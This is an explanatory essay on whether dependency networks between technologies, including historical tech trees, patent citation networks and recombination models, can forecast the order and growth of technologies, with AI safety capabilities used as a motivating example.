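# Can the dependencies between technologies predict which AI capabilities arrive first?

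## What a prerequisite network says about order

A prerequisite is something that must exist before another thing can. A steamboat needs a steam engine, and a skyscraper needs cheap steel. A prerequisite network is a diagram with an arrow from each technology to whatever depends on it, and no loops. Researchers in several fields have tried to use these diagrams to predict which technologies will appear and in what order. In artificial intelligence (AI), the order can matter more than the dates, because some capabilities could cause serious harm and researchers are still developing safety tools to detect or limit it. Here, a capability is something a system or technology can do to a stated standard, and it arrives when a system or technology first meets that standard.

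A prerequisite sets the earliest possible date for a technology, but the technology can arrive at any time after that. One prerequisite of the hourglass is glassblowing, which developed in the Middle East about 2,000 years ago. The earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, according to Étienne Fortier-Dubois, a writer who described his map of the history of technology in the magazine Asterisk in 2025. Someone in Roman times who knew that an hourglass needs blown glass could have correctly said that nobody would build one before glassblowing, but would have had no reason to expect a wait of about thirteen centuries.

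The order is odd too. Fully mechanical clocks appeared in Europe a few decades before 1338, so on the surviving evidence the complicated device came before the simple one. (The evidence may mislead. By about 1345 a clerk buying for an English royal ship could get a dozen glass timers in Flanders, which suggests that the trade was not brand new.)

### How long the wait lasts

A delay of thirteen centuries is probably not typical. Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. Most could not, according to Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). Powered flight, for instance, needed an engine with a high power-to-weight ratio. Such engines date from about 1880, so an aeroplane was feasible by the late 1880s at the earliest, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903. A few inventions, including the stethoscope, general anaesthesia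 and reinforced concrete, came long after they were feasible.

If that result holds, a list of prerequisites is a fair guide to roughly when something arrives. But Claude learned its history from records that also report the outcome, so its judgment that something was impossible earlier is not independent of the fact that nobody did it earlier. A wait of about fifteen years also counts as quick on this scale. If two AI capabilities become possible in the same year and their waits can vary by fifteen years, we can't tell from their prerequisites which will arrive first.

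The Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?* counts the wait for an invention from when it is technically possible and has a market at a price someone will pay. Technical possibility depends on the science, components, materials and manufacturing techniques. The length of the wait then depends on how much research effort there is, how fast researchers communicate, how big the opportunity looks and whether the invention is taboo. On this account, a normal wait was centuries before 1700, several decades in the 18th and 19th centuries, and is some years now. More than fifty years separate Newcomen's steam engine from Watt's, and penicillin took over a decade to get from Fleming's mould to a usable drug.

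The account is loose because anyone can blame any delay on taboo or weak demand, as a reader of the essay objected. But it does include research effort, demand and taboo, which a prerequisite network leaves out. These can hold one invention back for decades while another with the same prerequisites goes ahead.

### The historical tech tree

Fortier-Dubois calls his map the historical tech tree, after the research charts in strategy games such as *Civilization*. When he described it in Asterisk, it had more than 1,550 entries, from stone tools to robotaxis, joined by just over 1,700 links. It is technically a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows with no loops, rather than a tree, because its branches can rejoin. He built it largely by hand from Wikipedia, adding a link wherever he found one invention described as an improvement, application or consequence of another. He generally includes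 a technology if it has its own Wikipedia page and allows some new capability.

Each technology also needs a single date, which he had to choose. His default is the first practical version. For the light-emitting diode, that could mean a working device by the Soviet scientist Oleg Losev in 1927, the infrared and visible-light versions of 1962, or the first practical displays in 1968. Scotch tape dates from 1930, so whether the diode is older depends on which version counts. Any prediction about which of two things comes first needs to define in advance what counts as arriving, or the forecaster can decide the result afterwards by choosing the definition.

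Fortier-Dubois does not think the tree can be extrapolated to the next big technology. He compares it to political history, which doesn't necessarily help anyone predict current events. The project's website, which the blog (Roughly) Daily quoted in June 2025, also disclaims prediction, except in the weak sense that knowing history gives a better model of the world. This seems right for the tree as it stands, because it records only things that exist. To forecast from it, someone would have to add technologies that do not exist yet and guess what they will need, and the forecast would depend mostly on those guesses.

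### What an arrow can mean

The website describes the tree's connections as "prerequisites, improvements, inspirations", which are very different relationships. Another visualization of inventions and discoveries, by Boris Smus, has the same problem. Some of his links mark an inspiration, as when paved roads led to macadamized ones. Others mark a necessity, as when the steamboat required an improved steam engine. Still others mark a shortage, as when the scarcity of tin for bronze led the Phoenicians to sail into the Atlantic. Smus considers these links the least reliable part of his data.

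For predicting order, the important distinction is between strict and merely helpful prerequisites. A technology cannot arrive before a strict prerequisite, but with more effort or luck it can arrive before one that only makes it easier. Fortier-Dubois describes in Asterisk how the Colt revolver inspired an astronomer's rotating camera in 1874, which inspired a "photographic gun", which probably inspired Edison's movie camera of 1891. The line of descent is real, but it is hard to believe that cinema was impossible without revolvers. A forecaster who treated the revolver as a strict prerequisite would have predicted the right order but been wrong that no other order was possible.

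Another complication is that a technology may need all of its prerequisites or only one of them. Weather forecasting had to wait for the telegraph because earlier messages travelled too slowly to arrive ahead of the weather. But forecasting strictly needs only fast messages, which radio could have supplied too. Game designers also choose between these two rules. In the strategy game *Humankind*, according to its Fandom wiki, a player can research a technology with several prerequisites after unlocking just one of them.

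A predicted order can fail when there is another route to the same technology. Electric motors were driving automobiles by 1881, so a map that made the internal combustion engine a strict prerequisite of the car would be wrong, even though it would fit the Benz Patent-Motorwagen of 1885. It is easy to mistake one route for the only route when a technology does not exist yet, because nobody has seen the others.

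### What the network leaves open

Even when every arrow is strict and correct, a prerequisite network usually fixes only part of the order. It determines which item comes first in some pairs but not in others. Mathematicians call this a partial order. A pair is unordered when no chain of arrows connects its two items.

Here is a small example. A safety tool S needs two things, P and A. A dangerous capability D needs P and B. So P is a shared prerequisite, while A and B each matter to one side only. Five items make ten pairs. The network settles four of them:

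- P before S
- A before S
- P before D
- B before D

The other six are open, including the pair people would care about, S and D.

One way to see how open a pair is would be to write out every full sequence of the five items that respects the arrows. The last item has to be S or D, since each of the other three must come before something else. Suppose D is last. Then P and A must come before S, which they can do in two ways (P, A, S or A, P, S), and B can go into any of four positions in either. That makes eight sequences:

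| Start from P, A, S | Start from A, P, S |
|---|---|
| B P A S D | B A P S D |
| P B A S D | A B P S D |
| P A B S D | A P B S D |
| P A S B D | A P S B D |

If S is last, the same argument with the roles swapped gives another eight sequences, for 16 in all. S comes before D in exactly 8 of them, so this network doesn't help predict whether the tool arrives before the danger.

Some of the other open pairs are less balanced. No chain of arrows connects A and D, yet A comes before D in 14 of the 16 sequences, because D depends on two others and A depends on none. This count gives odds of seven to one that A arrives first only if all 16 sequences are equally likely, which is only a counting convention. If A is a hard problem that nobody is funding, D may well come first. The real odds that a tool arrives before a danger depend on effort and difficulty, which the arrows don't show.

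As in the example, any finite network that allows more than one full sequence leaves the order of at least one pair in real doubt. Aires, Chan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture* that there is always a pair in which each item comes first in at least roughly 28% of the sequences. Mathematicians have conjectured since the 1960s that this share can be raised to one third. They have proved it for networks of up to 14 items and for many special families, but not in general. The share can't be raised above one third, because of a network with three items in which X must come before Y and Z is free. The possible sequences are ZXY, XZY and XYZ, so Z precedes X in one of the three and Y in two.

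The order is even less certain in wide networks, where many items have no required order among them. *Proof of the Kahn–Saks Conjecture* (Aires, 2026) showed that a wide enough network has some pair whose odds of coming in either order are as close to 50–50 as one likes. Both theorems concern only the most balanced pair, and both give equal weight to every order the network allows.

The number of arrows in a network is therefore a poor guide to how many pairs of technologies it puts in order. A network with long chains is much more useful to a forecaster than one with many short branches. A network of 1,550 technologies, about the size of Fortier-Dubois's tree, contains about 1.2 million pairs. If 1,549 arrows joined the technologies in a single chain, they would settle the order of every pair. If the same number of arrows ran from one root technology to each of the others, they would settle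 the order of only 1,549 pairs.

Alternative routes make the order harder to predict. Suppose we add a sixth item, C, to the five-item network, and C can substitute for B, so that D needs P and either B or C. There would be 96 possible sequences if D had to have B (the original 16 times six positions for C), and also 96 if it had to have C. Both counts include the 70 sequences in which D comes after both B and C, so the total is 96 + 96 − 70 = 122. In 26 of these (96 − 70), D arrives before B. That was impossible in the original network, so a forecaster who had not thought of C would have been certain that B would come before D.

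### Four kinds of prediction

A claim that a network "predicts technology" could mean any of four things, and success at one is little evidence of success at another.

- **The order of a pair.** Will S arrive before D? The network answers for ordered pairs, provided that the arrows are strict and nobody finds another route.
- **The next possible step.** Once P and A exist, S is possible and D is not, unless B exists too. This is what a network is best suited to, and it is also the subject of recombination models, in which new technologies come from combining existing components. Possible does not mean imminent, as with the hourglass.
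- **The growth rate of a field.** How fast will tools like S improve? Arrows alone give no speed. A researcher has to add a measured relationship, for example between a field's position in the network and its past rate of improvement.
- **The date.** In what year will S arrive? This takes the dates of the prerequisites and the length of the wait after them, and the wait is the part that varies from years to centuries.

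A method could predict growth rates well but be useless for predicting which of two inventions comes first. It could also predict their order correctly and still be off by decades on the dates.

For a fair test of any of these, the researcher must fix the links and the threshold for arrival before knowing the outcome. Otherwise, when a car appears without a combustion engine, the researcher can redraw an arrow instead of counting a failed prediction. The test must also use later data that played no part in building the model. Researchers usually do this with a held-out test, fitting the model on data up to some year and judging it on the years after.

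The network should also outperform a simple baseline that ranks capabilities by difficulty and predicts that the easier ones arrive first. This baseline is strong because prerequisites tend to be easier than the things that need them. The network and the ranking will agree on most ordered pairs, so a high score for the network may only mean that difficulty predicts order. Many of those pairs are also too easy to count for much, since a steam engine, for example, comes before a steamboat by definition.

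The useful pairs for comparing the two methods are those on which they disagree. Signal flags are much simpler to make than telescopes, so a difficulty ranking would put them first. But navies did not use systems of flag signals until the late 1700s, well after the telescope was invented. The Roots of Progress explains this by the need for a telescope on board to make out the flags at a distance, a dependency that lets the network order this pair correctly. The ranking is also wrong about the hourglass and the mechanical clock, but the network gets no credit there because the known prerequisites do not connect the two devices. In the five-item example, a ranking predicts the order of all ten pairs and the network only four. A fair score has to include the pairs a method leaves unordered, because accuracy on the remaining pairs alone will overstate how useful the method is.

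### The charge of circularity

The signal flags also show a problem with much of the historical evidence. Someone brought the telescope into the explanation to account for a date that looked too late. The record of early technology is thin, so historians fill gaps in the dates with their beliefs about which technologies needed which others, but those beliefs come from the dates. A map drawn this way will agree with the historical order, so the agreement is almost no evidence that the map is right.

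Citation networks have chronological order built into them. In *Order in Innovation*, Ho, Price and colleagues (2023) built networks for eight vaccines, with over three million citations in all. Each network starts from a regulator's approval of one vaccine and works back through clinical trials, patents and papers. They placed each document by the longest chain of citations between it and the approval, and found that this position correlated strongly with the calendar date. That correlation is almost unavoidable because, as they point out, a document cannot cite a later one. They removed the 0.07% of citations that formed loops.

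The time between steps is more informative than their order, because the method does not determine it in advance. In the network for the smallpox vaccine Imvanex, one step along the longest chain took from 50 to 1,300 days among the early papers and about a year among the later ones. These intervals still would not have helped a forecaster much, because each network starts from a vaccine that succeeded. Research that looked just as promising but did not feed into an approved vaccine is mostly absent.

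Engineering can answer the objection by supporting an arrow without relying on dates. An engineer can calculate how much power per kilogram an aeroplane needs without knowing when anyone first flew, so the arrow from light engines to powered flight is well supported. Someone could also build a device using only the materials and methods of an earlier period, and a single success would show that a supposed prerequisite was not strictly necessary. The Roots of Progress argues that anyone who claims an invention could have come much earlier must examine every part, material and manufacturing process and rule out each one as the thing that held it back. For example, the fact that the Romans had blown glass is not enough to show that they could have made a good hourglass.

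Searches for a missing prerequisite sometimes find none. According to a list of late inventions at The Roots of Progress, the historian Anton Howes found no technological, economic, legal or social barrier to inventing the flying shuttle, a weaving device, before it appeared in 1733. Such results are mildly reassuring, because explanations based on missing prerequisites would be worth very little if researchers could always produce one.

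Independent inventions would be even better evidence. If societies with no contact always developed the same two technologies in the same order, that order would be unlikely to be an accident of one history. Fortier-Dubois's tree mostly omits these cases to keep the diagram readable. It shows only the first invention of each technology, with exceptions such as writing, which people invented independently three or four times. This is sensible for readers exploring the past, but it removes the repeated trials needed to test the arrows.

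## Patent classes: forecasting how fast technologies grow

Patents provide far more data than any hand-built history of inventions. Each patent is dated and usually lists the earlier patents it builds on, and patent offices sort patents into classes by technology. Researchers can use the citations to work out which technologies draw on which, and check their forecasts against millions of later patents. Of the four kinds of prediction, they have mostly tried to predict how fast a field will grow.

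A network of patent classes has loops, though, so it is not a prerequisite network. A patent can only cite earlier patents, but two classes can each cite the other. For example, patents on computer peripherals cite patents on computer communications, and communications patents cite peripherals patents too, but less heavily. The citations show how much each field draws on the other, but not which had to come first.

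### Fields with busy neighbours

In *Innovation network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) analysed 1.8 million US patents filed from 1975 to 2004. From the citations of 1975 to 1994, they calculated how often patents in each field cite patents in every other field in each of the ten years after the cited invention. They then multiplied these rates by the number of patents the other fields had recently produced, and added up the results to predict how much the citing field would patent.

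Coatings and the combined field of nuclear and X-ray technology had similar patenting rates from 1975 to 1984. About a quarter of the nuclear and X-ray field's citations to other fields went to electrical measuring and testing. Coatings relied about as heavily on miscellaneous chemicals, which grew considerably faster than electrical measuring and testing from 1985 to 1994. In the ten years after 1995, coatings grew twice as much as nuclear and X-ray technology.

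Across 36 broad fields, the predictions explain 55% of the variation in patenting from 1995 to 2004, partly because large fields tend to stay large. After Acemoglu and colleagues removed each field's usual level and the changes common to all fields in a given year, the figure was 14%. Across 353 narrower classes, a prediction 10% higher went with about 3.5% more patents over the decade, allowing for the class's earlier patenting. When the researchers used growth in patenting as the outcome instead, the 3.5% fell to about 1%.

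None of this is quite a forecast, because the prediction for 2004 uses other fields' patents from as late as 2003, and the percentages describe how well a regression fits the same years used to estimate it.

### An equation for linked growth

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, run a stricter test on 9.83 million US patents from 1836 to 2017, with over 91 million citations. Their network has about 650 patent classes. When a patent that belongs to two classes cites a patent in a third, they credit each of the two with half a citation. They then convert each class's citations into shares, so a class that makes 60% of its citations to itself, 30% to a second class and 10% to a third has links of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They build a separate network for each year, starting in 1947 because earlier patents did not document their citations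 well.

In their model, the new knowledge that a class produces depends on research effort multiplied by the stocks of knowledge in the classes it cites, including its own. A class with strong links to a large stock gets more from the same effort. Once growth has settled down to a steady rate, the model reduces to this equation:

gᵢ = αλᵢ + β(Wᵢ₁g₁ + Wᵢ₂g₂ + …)

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of class i, λᵢ is the growth rate of research effort in that class, and Wᵢ₁ is the share of its citations that go to class 1. α and β set how much effort and existing knowledge matter. So a class's growth is the part that comes from its own research effort plus β times the average growth of the classes it cites, weighted by citations.

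Pichler and colleagues illustrate this with two technologies. Both α and β are 0.5, and research effort grows by 2% a year in technology 1 and 5% in technology 2. If each technology cites only itself, the equation for technology 1 is g₁ = 1% + 0.5g₁, so it grows by 2% a year. The same calculation gives 5% for technology 2.

Now suppose each technology splits its citations evenly between the two. Both then benefit from the average growth rate, m:

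- g₁ = 1% + 0.5m
- g₂ = 2.5% + 0.5m

Averaging the two lines gives m = 1.75% + 0.5m, so m is 3.5%. Technology 1 therefore grows at 2.75% and technology 2 at 4.25%. The slow technology gains from its fast neighbour but also holds it back.

The example also shows that when progress in each of two technologies helps the other, it is harder to speed up one relative to the other. If effort in technology 1 grows at 4% instead of 2%, its growth rises to 4.25%, but technology 2's growth also rises, to 4.75%, with no extra effort put into it. If technology 1 were a safety tool and technology 2 the danger it guards against, the extra research would narrow the gap between their growth rates by one percentage point, from 1.5 to 0.5. Without the links, it would have narrowed the gap by two points, from 3 to 1. The parameters are invented, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on these particular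 values.

### The test on later years

Pichler and colleagues fitted the model to patents from 1947 to 2002, then forecast how many patents each class would receive each year from 2003 to 2017. They compared these forecasts with those of standard time-series models, which extrapolate each class from its own past.

They ran the test in two ways. In the first, they gave the model the actual growth of neighbouring classes after 2002. A forecaster in 2002 could not have had this data, but using it tests whether linked classes move together. In the second, they gave the model only information available by 2002.

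| | Neighbours' future growth known | Neighbours' future growth unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain over time-series models | 28% | 20% |
| Classes forecast better on average | 86% | 63% |
| Classes forecast significantly better | 69% | 41% |
| Classes forecast significantly worse | 6% | 18% |

Each gain is the time-series model's percentage error minus the network model's. Suppose a class receives 100 patents, the time-series model predicts 150 and the network model predicts 130. The errors are 50% and 30%, so the gain is 20%, although the error fell by 40% in relative terms.

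The right-hand column matters for forecasting, and it shows modest success. Using the network improved forecasts in most classes, but made them worse on average in more than a third. A forecaster would not know in advance whether it would help with a particular technology.

The average gain of 20% may also overstate the network model's advantage. Percentage error can't exceed 100% when a forecast is too low, but it has no limit when a forecast is too high. A few classes in which the time-series model extrapolated a boom that then ended could account for much of the average gain. The network model blends each class with its neighbours, which probably makes its forecasts less extreme and so better suited to this way of scoring.

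The counts of significant results in either direction may also be too high, because the significance test treats the years as independent evidence. All fifteen forecasts for a class start from 2002, so one unexpected boom can make the forecasts wrong for several years in a row.

Patent offices regularly redraw the classes and move old patents into the new ones. Pichler and colleagues used the latest classification, so their class boundaries reflect knowledge nobody had in 2002. Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, had already described this problem as a kind of "data snooping", but doubted that using today's classes changes most results much.

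### Shared causes

Two linked classes can grow together without either helping the other. A boom in consumer electronics, for example, could bring money into both chip design and chip-making equipment. Pichler and colleagues assume that research effort grows at a constant rate in each class, and they estimate that rate from the patents rather than measuring effort directly. If funding or demand surges in several linked classes at once, the model can wrongly count the resulting growth as an effect of knowledge passing between them. Their estimate of β is very high, from 0.85 for one-year growth to 0.94 for ten-year growth, and shared surges could be part of the reason.

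The forecasts that use neighbours' actual growth are the most exposed to this. Their largest gain, about 63%, was in 2009. Perhaps the recession or a change in how fast the patent office worked affected many related classes at once. If so, the neighbours' growth would have improved the forecasts even if no knowledge had passed between classes.

Pichler and colleagues tested whether the links matter by rewiring the network at random 1,000 times. The correlation between a class's growth and that of its neighbours fell to around zero, so the pattern is more than a general rise in patenting. But classes that cite each other also tend to share customers and research budgets. Random rewiring breaks those ties along with the citations, so the test can't show which of them produces the correlation.

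The direction of the citations gives a better test. If linked fields merely shared a boom, growth in the fields that cite a given field should predict its patenting about as well as growth in the fields it cites. Acemoglu and colleagues compared the two and found that most of the predictive power came from the cited fields. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but weaker evidence against the possibility that funding reached basic fields first and applied fields a few years later, because funding would then have moved in the same direction as knowledge. Their results also depend on keeping at least some of the computer and communications fields in the data, so much of the evidence may come from the computing boom of the 1990s.

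*Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) provides more direct evidence on demand. An industry's past output had almost no relationship with its later patenting once the paper's regression controlled for other factors. However, output is a rough measure of demand, and the result concerns an industry's own market, so it doesn't show whether neighbouring technologies respond to the same customers.

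A cleaner test would need something, such as a local tax credit, that increased research in one field for reasons unrelated to demand in the next field. On this evidence, some knowledge probably passes along the links, but we can't tell how much of the correlation it explains.

This uncertainty matters more for funding research than for forecasting. Even if a shared cause explains the pattern, forecasts remain usable for as long as that cause lasts. But Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, argue that a planner who values long-term growth should direct more research towards the fields at the centre of the network. That advice works only if research in those fields helps the others.

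### Why growth is different from arrival

Even perfect growth forecasts would not be enough to predict the order in which capabilities arrive. In the two-technology example, suppose that stocks of knowledge translate directly into performance, and that technology 1 needs 20% more knowledge to reach its threshold while technology 2 needs 50% more. Growing at 2.75% a year, technology 1 reaches its threshold in about 6.6 years. Technology 2 grows faster, at 4.25% a year, but takes about 9.5 years. A forecaster would also have to know how far each technology is from its threshold, which patent counts don't measure.

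The model also can't produce a new technology. It multiplies research effort by existing stocks of knowledge, so if a class relies at all on its own past work and has none, the product is zero and the class never begins. Percentage growth from zero patents is also undefined. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored the emergence of breakthrough technologies by keeping the number of classes fixed.

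The list of classes changes all the time. By 2015 the US patent office had moved 40% of the patents it granted in 1976 to a different main class, according to Lafond and Kim. Artificial intelligence is one of their examples. In 1963 the office granted a patent for an "adaptive neuron having improved output" and filed it under electrical communications. It created a class for AI only in 1998, and then moved the neuron patent there along with more than a thousand other old patents. Most of these came from two computing classes that no longer exist. Even accurate growth forecasts for every class in the 1980s would not have included one for AI.

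The date a class was created also doesn't show when a capability arrived. Lafond and Kim found that almost every class is younger than the oldest patent in it, and the AI class is 35 years younger than the neuron patent it contains. The date of the first patent is not much better, because a patent describes an invention without showing that it performs to any particular standard. Some advances never appear in the data because the law does not allow a patent or nobody applies for one.

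The classes are also too broad for the comparisons that matter in AI safety. There are only about 650 classes for all of technology, so a method for inspecting neural networks and a method for making them more powerful would probably fall in the same one. A forecast that the class will grow by 10% would then not help predict which method will work first.

### Forecasting a class that does not exist yet

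Newer patent studies predict things other than growth, but they still start from existing categories. *Modeling Innovation Ecosystem Dynamics through Interacting Reinforced Bernoulli Processes* (Aletti, Crimaldi and colleagues, revised April 2026) puts about 5 million US patents in order of publication and models whether each one succeeds in each of eight very broad categories. A patent succeeds in a category if, within five years, it receives more than 80% as many citations from that category as the most-cited patent from its own year and field.

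In their model, every success makes later successes more likely, both in the same category and in the others. The chance that the next patent succeeds in category h is

(θₕ + γ₁ₕS₁ + γ₂ₕS₂ + …) / (c + t)

where t is the number of patents so far, S₁ is the number of past successes in category 1, and γ₁ₕ is how strongly those successes help category h. The constants θₕ and c set the starting conditions. If the γ terms are not strong enough to keep up with t, successes become rarer as patents accumulate.

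Aletti and colleagues find that successes grow roughly as the number of patents raised to the power 0.689, so twice as many patents bring only about 1.6 times as many successes. They argue that their definition of success doesn't automatically produce this slowdown. The definition may still contribute, because the most-cited patent in a larger group will usually have more citations, so the other patents need more citations to count as successes.

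They also estimate how strongly the categories interact, on a scale from 0, where each category depends only on its own past successes, to 1, where it depends equally on those of all categories. Under the simplifying assumption that every pair of categories interacts equally, the estimate is 0.643. They note that common outside causes could also produce the shared pattern of growth, so the problem of funding and demand remains. The model keeps the same eight categories throughout, so it does not predict new ones.

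Other researchers forecast combinations of categories. *Uncovering multi-technology convergence patterns with hypergraphs* (2025) uses 2.63 million US patents from 1984 to 2023 to estimate which groups of patent codes will appear together in future. This is closer to predicting the next possible step, but it only covers codes that already exist.

Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026), in *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, treat the first patent to pair two existing classification codes as the start of a new technology. For 201,710 of these pairings, they tried to predict from information available in the first year which of three patterns later reuse would follow. Their best score was 0.914, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but predicting from the pairing's calendar year alone scored 0.874.

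The prediction also begins only after the new technology has arrived. Yousef and colleagues left out pairings that inventors reused fewer than 20 times, so the sample contains only relative successes. They also divided the pairings at random between fitting and testing, so the model learned from the same years they tested it on, whereas a forecaster working in 2026 has no examples from 2030 to learn from.

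Regions offer another way to study arrival. Many take up the same technology at different times, which in principle gives the repeated trials that a history of first inventions lacks. *Technology networks* (Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues, 2018) uses patents from more than 3,000 regions in 39 countries. It draws a link from one field to another if regions specialising in the first specialised in the second a year later more often than expected by chance. But regions copy each other, so most take up a field that already exists elsewhere. The measure also doesn't require a region to be new to the second field, and the fields again come from a fixed list, this time of 121.

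*Prediction of Emerging Technologies Based on Analysis of the U.S. Patent Citation Network* (Érdi, Makovi and colleagues, 2012) is the only one of these studies that tested its method on a new class. It described each patent by the mix of outside fields that cited it, then grouped patents with similar mixes. The test covered patents on agriculture, food and textiles, using only data up to the start of 1991. One of the seven resulting groups closely matched class 442, which the patent office did not create until 1997, with a correlation of 0.91.

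The match is real and came six years early, but it is only one, in an area the researchers chose partly because they knew it contained a new class. They describe the groups as candidates for experts to examine. Judging the method would require knowing how many groups never became classes and how many new classes the method missed.

Class 442, which covers fabrics, is not a new technology either. Lafond and Kim found that over 98% of the earlier patents whose origin they could trace came from a single older class for miscellaneous materials. The oldest patent in Class 442 dates from 1845 and describes how Charles Goodyear applied rubber to woven cloth. Érdi and colleagues therefore anticipated a decision to file textile patents separately.

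## Recombination models: which combinations become possible first

The growth equation of Pichler and colleagues can't represent the appearance of a new technology. Recombination models are meant to do this. They treat each new technology as a combination of existing components, so in principle the components available today determine what people can make next.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls this set of next steps the adjacent possible. In chemistry, *Kauffman's Law* (Kauffman, 2004) defines it as the new molecules that existing ones can form. An essay on the website WEKU (2011) gives the example of a flask of 1,000 kinds of organic molecule. Anything that one reaction could make from them is in the adjacent possible. A molecule that takes two reactions is outside it until the first has happened. Kauffman thinks technology advances in the same way and that some law may govern the advance,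 but he is very unsure of the one he proposes.

The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009) that inventors create technologies by combining building blocks, and that a few of these technologies become building blocks themselves. Arthur and Wolfgang Polak give the example of radio in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2004). Engineers made the amplifier in 1912 from a type of vacuum tube and other existing parts. The amplifier made the oscillator possible, and the oscillator went into the transmitters and receivers that led to broadcasting. Arthur adds that building blocks also come from newly discovered natural phenomena, which inventors can't get by rearranging old parts.

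### Evolving circuits from simple parts

Arthur and Polak built a computer simulation of this process. Its technologies are logic circuits, which turn one string of 0s and 1s into another. A run starts with one primitive circuit, the NAND gate, and a list of goals that ranges from simple logical operations such as NOT to the addition of two 8-bit numbers. At each step, the program randomly wires together up to 12 circuits and checks the result against the goals. If the new circuit comes closer to a goal than any existing circuit, or does the same job more efficiently, the program keeps it as a component for later steps.

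The program produced circuits as complex as a 4-bit adder within 250,000 steps. When Arthur and Polak cut the list of goals to those useful for addition, an 8-bit adder appeared within 64,000 steps. With the full list, some runs took over 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder. The number of possible functions with as many inputs and outputs as an 8-bit adder has more than 177,000 digits, so the program could not have found the right one by luck. It built the adder by making simpler circuits first and reusing them.

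One of those simpler circuits is the full adder, which adds two binary digits and a carry, as in one column of a long addition. When Arthur and Polak removed it from the goals for addition, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in one million steps. The program could still produce a full adder by chance, but it no longer had a goal that would make it keep one, or anything close to one.

When the full adder was included as a goal, the 2-bit adder occasionally appeared before it, because partial attempts at the full adder were useful for both. A finished full adder was therefore helpful but not required for the 2-bit adder. Having the full adder as a goal was close to essential in this simulation, but a prerequisite network would leave that goal out.

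A useful intermediate step may also be one that nobody would think to put on a map. The program built one 2-bit adder around a circuit labelled TECH-712, which got two of the three output digits right, and then added parts to correct the third. TECH-712 met none of the goals, so it would not appear on a list of finished technologies.

Arthur suggests in *An Experiment in Evolution* that radar might not have developed without radio and the need for radio communication. The simulation only weakly supports this, because engineers who want radar can see that they will need an amplifier, and can set out to make one even if nobody else has a use for it. The program can't plan like that, and Arthur and Polak acknowledge that inventors rarely combine parts at random.

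### What changes when the program runs again

Arthur and Polak could run their program many times, which is impossible with history. The same simple circuits appeared in different orders, and some complex ones never appeared. NOT is simpler than implication ("if A, then B"), yet in some runs implication came first, and the program then used it as a part in many other circuits. Complex circuits reliably came after simpler ones of some kind, but which simple ones came first was partly luck.

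The waiting times varied too. Suyama and Sato (2020), in *Investigation Into Open-Ended Fitness Landscape Through Evolutionary Logical Circuits*, ran a modified version of the program with 16 goals. With one simulated inventor, none of the 20 runs met all the goals within 100,000 trials. With eight inventors sharing their circuits, all 20 runs did, but the fastest took 37,000 trials and the slowest 77,000. These 20 runs had the same goals, starting component and number of inventors, so chance alone made the slowest take about twice as long as the fastest. A forecaster with a perfect map of the circuits still could not have predicted when the last goal would be met.

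Inventions came in bursts separated by plateaus. Eight inventors were less than eight times as productive as one, by this measure. Suyama and Sato suggest that further inventions depend on simpler circuits being invented first, however many inventors are working.

### Why components overtake one another

*Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) studies the same process with mathematics instead of a simulated search. In its model, a person acquires components one at a time and can make a product as soon as they have all of its components. A product's complexity is the number of distinct components in it. A component's usefulness is the number of makeable products that contain it.

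They used three sets of data:

| | Components | Products | How often components overtake one another in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 26 letters | 79,258 English words | Rarely |
| Cooking | 381 ingredients | 56,498 recipes | Sometimes |
| Software | 993 development tools | 1,158 software products | Often |

To see why overtaking happens, suppose you have 10 components, including X and Y. X appears in four makeable products of complexity 2, and Y appears in one makeable product of complexity 4. Each product containing X needs one other component. If you double your collection, you are about twice as likely to have any given component, so X should appear in about eight makeable products. Each product of complexity 4 containing Y needs three other components. After the doubling, you are about 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as likely to have all three, so Y should also appear in about eight.

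With n components in the collection, the number of makeable products of complexity s that contain a given component grows roughly as n to the power s − 1. (The total number of makeable products of complexity s grows faster, roughly as n to the power s, because none of their components is guaranteed to be in the collection.) At 30 components, X is in about 4 × 3 = 12 products and Y is in about 3³ = 27.

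This rule is accurate only when n is much larger than s. Fink and colleagues also prove an exact formula, which gives Y a bigger lead:

| Components held | X, rough rule | Y, rough rule | X, exact average | Y, exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 8.4 | 11.5 |
| 30 | 12 | 27 | 12.9 | 43.5 |

By the exact formula, Y moves ahead at 18 components. Both versions average over every possible choice of the other components, so a particular collection might contain none of the components Y needs.

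Overtaking is common in software because the tools differ widely in the complexity of the products that use them. Letters differ very little in this respect, so the best letters in a small collection are also the best in a large one. Fink and colleagues found that acquiring the software tools that were most useful at the time gave about ten times as many products at first, but acquiring the ones that would be most useful in the end gave more later.

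### Forecasting cayenne and cocoa

Fink and colleagues tested whether someone could predict overtaking. They started with a small kitchen of the first 127 ingredients in alphabetical order, from almond to fenugreek, which is enough to make 597 of the recipes. Cocoa was in 89 of these and cayenne in 43. They then used the rough rule to forecast how many recipes would contain each ingredient in the full kitchen of 381 ingredients.

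| | Small kitchen | Forecast for full kitchen | Actual full kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayenne | 43 | 3,569 | 7,950 |
| Cocoa | 89 | 1,485 | 4,801 |

The forecast correctly predicted the overtaking, but its totals were both less than half the true figures. Fink and colleagues describe the estimates as within 9% and 13%, but they calculated those percentages from the logarithms of the totals.

Even the successful part of the forecast depended on one recipe, the only one of the 43 cayenne recipes with eight ingredients. The full kitchen is three times the size of the small one, so the rule multiplies that recipe by 3⁷, or 2,187, which is more than half of cayenne's forecast total. Without that recipe, the forecast for cayenne would have been 1,382, and cocoa would have stayed ahead.

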